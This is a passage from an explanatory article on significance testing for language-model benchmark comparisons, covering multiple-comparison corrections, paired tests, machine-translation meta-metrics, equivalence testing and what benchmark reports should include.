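In the *evalci* analysis of nine models on MMLU, all three unseparated pairs had the same corrected p-value, 0.065. This follows from how Holm's method adjusts p-values. The published accuracies give these results under an ordinary unpaired z-test:

| Pair | Gap (points) | p-value | Multiplied by | Result | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 0.017 | 3 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
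| Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | 0.025 | 2 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.029 | 1 | 0.029 | 0.052 |

Holm's method raises the second and third adjusted p-values to 0.052, the value of the first, because they would otherwise be lower than it. The permutation tests in *evalci* gave slightly larger p-values, so all three adjusted values are 0.065 instead.

The other five neighbouring pairs also share an adjusted p-value, 0.0036, because a permutation test with 9,999 random shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.0001, and Holm multiplies the smallest of 36 p-values by 36. This value therefore depends on the number of shuffles as well as the strength of the evidence. In both cases the adjusted p-values hide differences between the pairs, which is a good reason to publish the uncorrected ones too.

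These tests were unpaired. If pairing halved the variance, as Wang found is typical, the largest of the three p-values would fall to about 0.002, and all 36 pairs would differ significantly after Holm's correction. The published totals may also not be comparable, which no significance test can detect. It is unclear from their source whether one team ran every model in the same way or copied some scores from the developers' own reports, and a different prompt could easily change a score by a point.

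### What means and standard errors leave out

*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola et al., 2026) uses t-tests with a Bonferroni correction to compare an Italian language model, EngGPT2, with 15 others. Its main tables give each model's mean score and standard error. From these figures, a reader can run only an unpaired test, such as Welch's t-test, which allows the two models' scores to have different variances.

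On the 2025 AIME, a set of 30 competition problems, EngGPT2 solved 15 at least once in eight attempts and GPT-5 nano solved 26. Welch's test gives p = 0.002. The result of a paired test depends on which problems each model solved. If GPT-5 nano solved every problem that EngGPT2 did, plus 11 more, the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.001. If the two overlapped as little as possible, GPT-5 nano alone solved 15 problems and EngGPT2 alone solved 4, which gives p = 0.02. After a Bonferroni correction for 15 comparisons, EngGPT2 against each rival, the McNemar result of p = 0.001 would be significant and that of p = 0.02 would not. Neither would be significant after a correction for all 120 pairs.

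Sassella and colleagues found that only gpt-oss-20b, which solved 28 of the 30 problems from 2025, was significantly better than EngGPT2 on the AIME problems. They suggest that the small number of problems partly explains why other models' leads over EngGPT2 were not significant.

Scores on individual items also let readers catch mistakes. In the paper's results on tool use, FastwebMIIA-7B scored 0.0% on multi-turn conversations, with a standard error of 1.6 points, but a model that fails every item has a standard error of zero. Throughout the table, the standard errors for this category fit the scores in the next column much better, so the two sets were probably swapped. Swapping them back changes the comparison between EngGPT2, which scored 1.0% on these conversations, and Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 7.4%. With the printed standard errors, z is 2.6, which is too low for significance among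 120 pairs. With the standard errors from the next column, z is 6.5, which is high enough.

### Ranking metrics by their agreement with people

Researchers also use significance tests to compare the metrics themselves. In machine translation, they judge an automatic metric by how well it agrees with human ratings of the same translations, and call a measure of that agreement a meta-metric. A meta-metric also has discriminative power, the share of metric pairs that it separates.

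WMT used pairwise accuracy from 2021 to 2023. It is the share of pairs of translation systems that the metric and the human raters put in the same order. It treats a near-tie the same as an obvious difference. Thompson and colleagues proposed soft pairwise accuracy, which compares p-values instead:

soft pairwise accuracy = average over all pairs of systems of 1 − |p_human − p_metric|

These one-sided p-values are near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if the second is, and 0.5 if the two are tied. Suppose the human ratings give 0.45 for a pair and the metric gives 0.55. Both indicate a near-tie, so the pair scores 0.90, whereas pairwise accuracy gives it 0 because the order differs. If the human ratings give 0.01 and the metric gives 0.40, the order is the same but the metric gives much weaker evidence for it, so the pair scores 0.61 instead of 1.

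Thompson and colleagues tested the change on six sets of WMT data from 2022 and 2023. On average, soft pairwise accuracy produced 31% more significant comparisons between metrics and 40% more clusters than pairwise accuracy did. For English-to-German translation in 2022, it separated 163 of the 210 pairs of metrics, up from 108, which raised discriminative power from 51% to 78%. One reason is that pairwise accuracy can take only a limited number of values. The 14 translation systems form 91 pairs, and the 21 metrics received only 11 different scores.

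The ranking of metrics also changed less under soft pairwise accuracy when the researchers removed some of the translation systems. This stability is better evidence for the measure than the extra pairs it separated. Scores from test sets of different sizes are not directly comparable, because with more sentences the p-values for systems that really differ move towards 0 or 1, and the result approaches ordinary pairwise accuracy.

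Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, rank metrics by how much human work they save. Their method estimates the gap between two translation systems from a small set of sentences with human ratings and a large set with only automatic scores:

estimated gap = human gap + λ × (metric gap on the large set − metric gap on the small set)

The term in brackets corrects for any advantage one system had by chance on the small set. It averages zero even if the metric is biased, so for a fixed λ the estimate is unbiased. The best λ depends on how closely the metric's paired differences follow the human ones.

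If the large set is much larger than the small one, the share of human ratings saved is the square of the correlation between the two kinds of paired difference. With a correlation of 0.6, the saving is 36%, so 640 rated sentences give the same precision as 1,000 without the metric. The paper's meta-metric, the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio, averages this share over all pairs of systems. The researchers report that it separates metrics better and ranks them more consistently than existing meta-metrics for comparing systems, including soft pairwise accuracy.

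The ratio measures how useful a metric is within this method, not how well it agrees with human raters. Because the ratio squares the correlation, a metric that consistently prefers the worse translation gets the same score as one that prefers the better translation equally consistently. Such a metric can still reduce the number of human ratings needed, but it would be a very poor replacement for them.

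### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "equal"

The Italian models EngGPT2 and Velvet-14B scored 71.0% and 65.9% on one version of ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 science questions. Sassella and colleagues describe them as "comparable" because their corrected test found no significant difference. However, the published standard errors give an uncorrected 95% interval of about 1.4 to 8.8 points for the gap. The evidence favours EngGPT2, though not strongly enough to pass a correction for 120 pairs.

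Calling two models equivalent requires the equivalence test described earlier, with the margin set at the largest gap that would make no practical difference. At the 0.05 level, two models pass if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

For Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol on APEX-Accounting, the 90% interval for the difference in score runs from roughly −2 to 4.5 points. This is enough to show that the two models are within 5 points of each other, but not that they are within 3. A 5-point margin would be hard to defend on this benchmark because it is larger than the gap between the top two models. If the two models were exactly equal, the benchmark would need about 1,400 tasks, almost nine times as many as it has, for an 80% chance of showing that they are within 2 points of each other.

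Two models can also be both significantly different and equivalent. For example, if the 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.3 to 1.1 points, it excludes zero but lies within a 2-point margin. To call a group of models equivalent, the analyst has to show that every pair in it is within the margin, not just that the models share a letter or cluster.

### What a report should include

To repeat the analysis or try a different correction, a reader needs the following:

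- **Scores.** The best record is the full score matrix, with labels for any clusters of items. If the items are private, the developer can publish summaries instead. For right-or-wrong scores, the number of items each model got right and the number each pair both got right are enough for every McNemar test. For nine models, that is 45 numbers, and they reveal nothing about the questions. For graded scores, the variances and covariances of the models' scores, together with their means, are enough for paired t-tests.
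- **Models and runs.** This includes the exact versions and settings, the number of answers to each item and how the analyst combined them.
- **Missing results.** The report should say which failures count as zero, which items are left out and how many items each comparison uses. In APEX-Accounting, the number varies from 156 to 160.
- **The test.** Readers need to know whether it was paired, whether it was one-sided or two-sided, how it handled clusters and, for resampling tests, the number of draws.
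- **The family and the correction.** The report should give the number of comparisons, the error rate the correction controls, the threshold and whether the analyst chose them before seeing the scores. If there are several metrics, it should also say whether the correction covers each one separately, as in the computer-aided design benchmark discussed earlier.
- **The results for every pair.** These are the gap, its interval, and the p-value before and after correction. The report should say whether the intervals are corrected too.
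- **The rule for any groups or clusters.** Without it, a reader can't tell whether two models in different clusters differ significantly.
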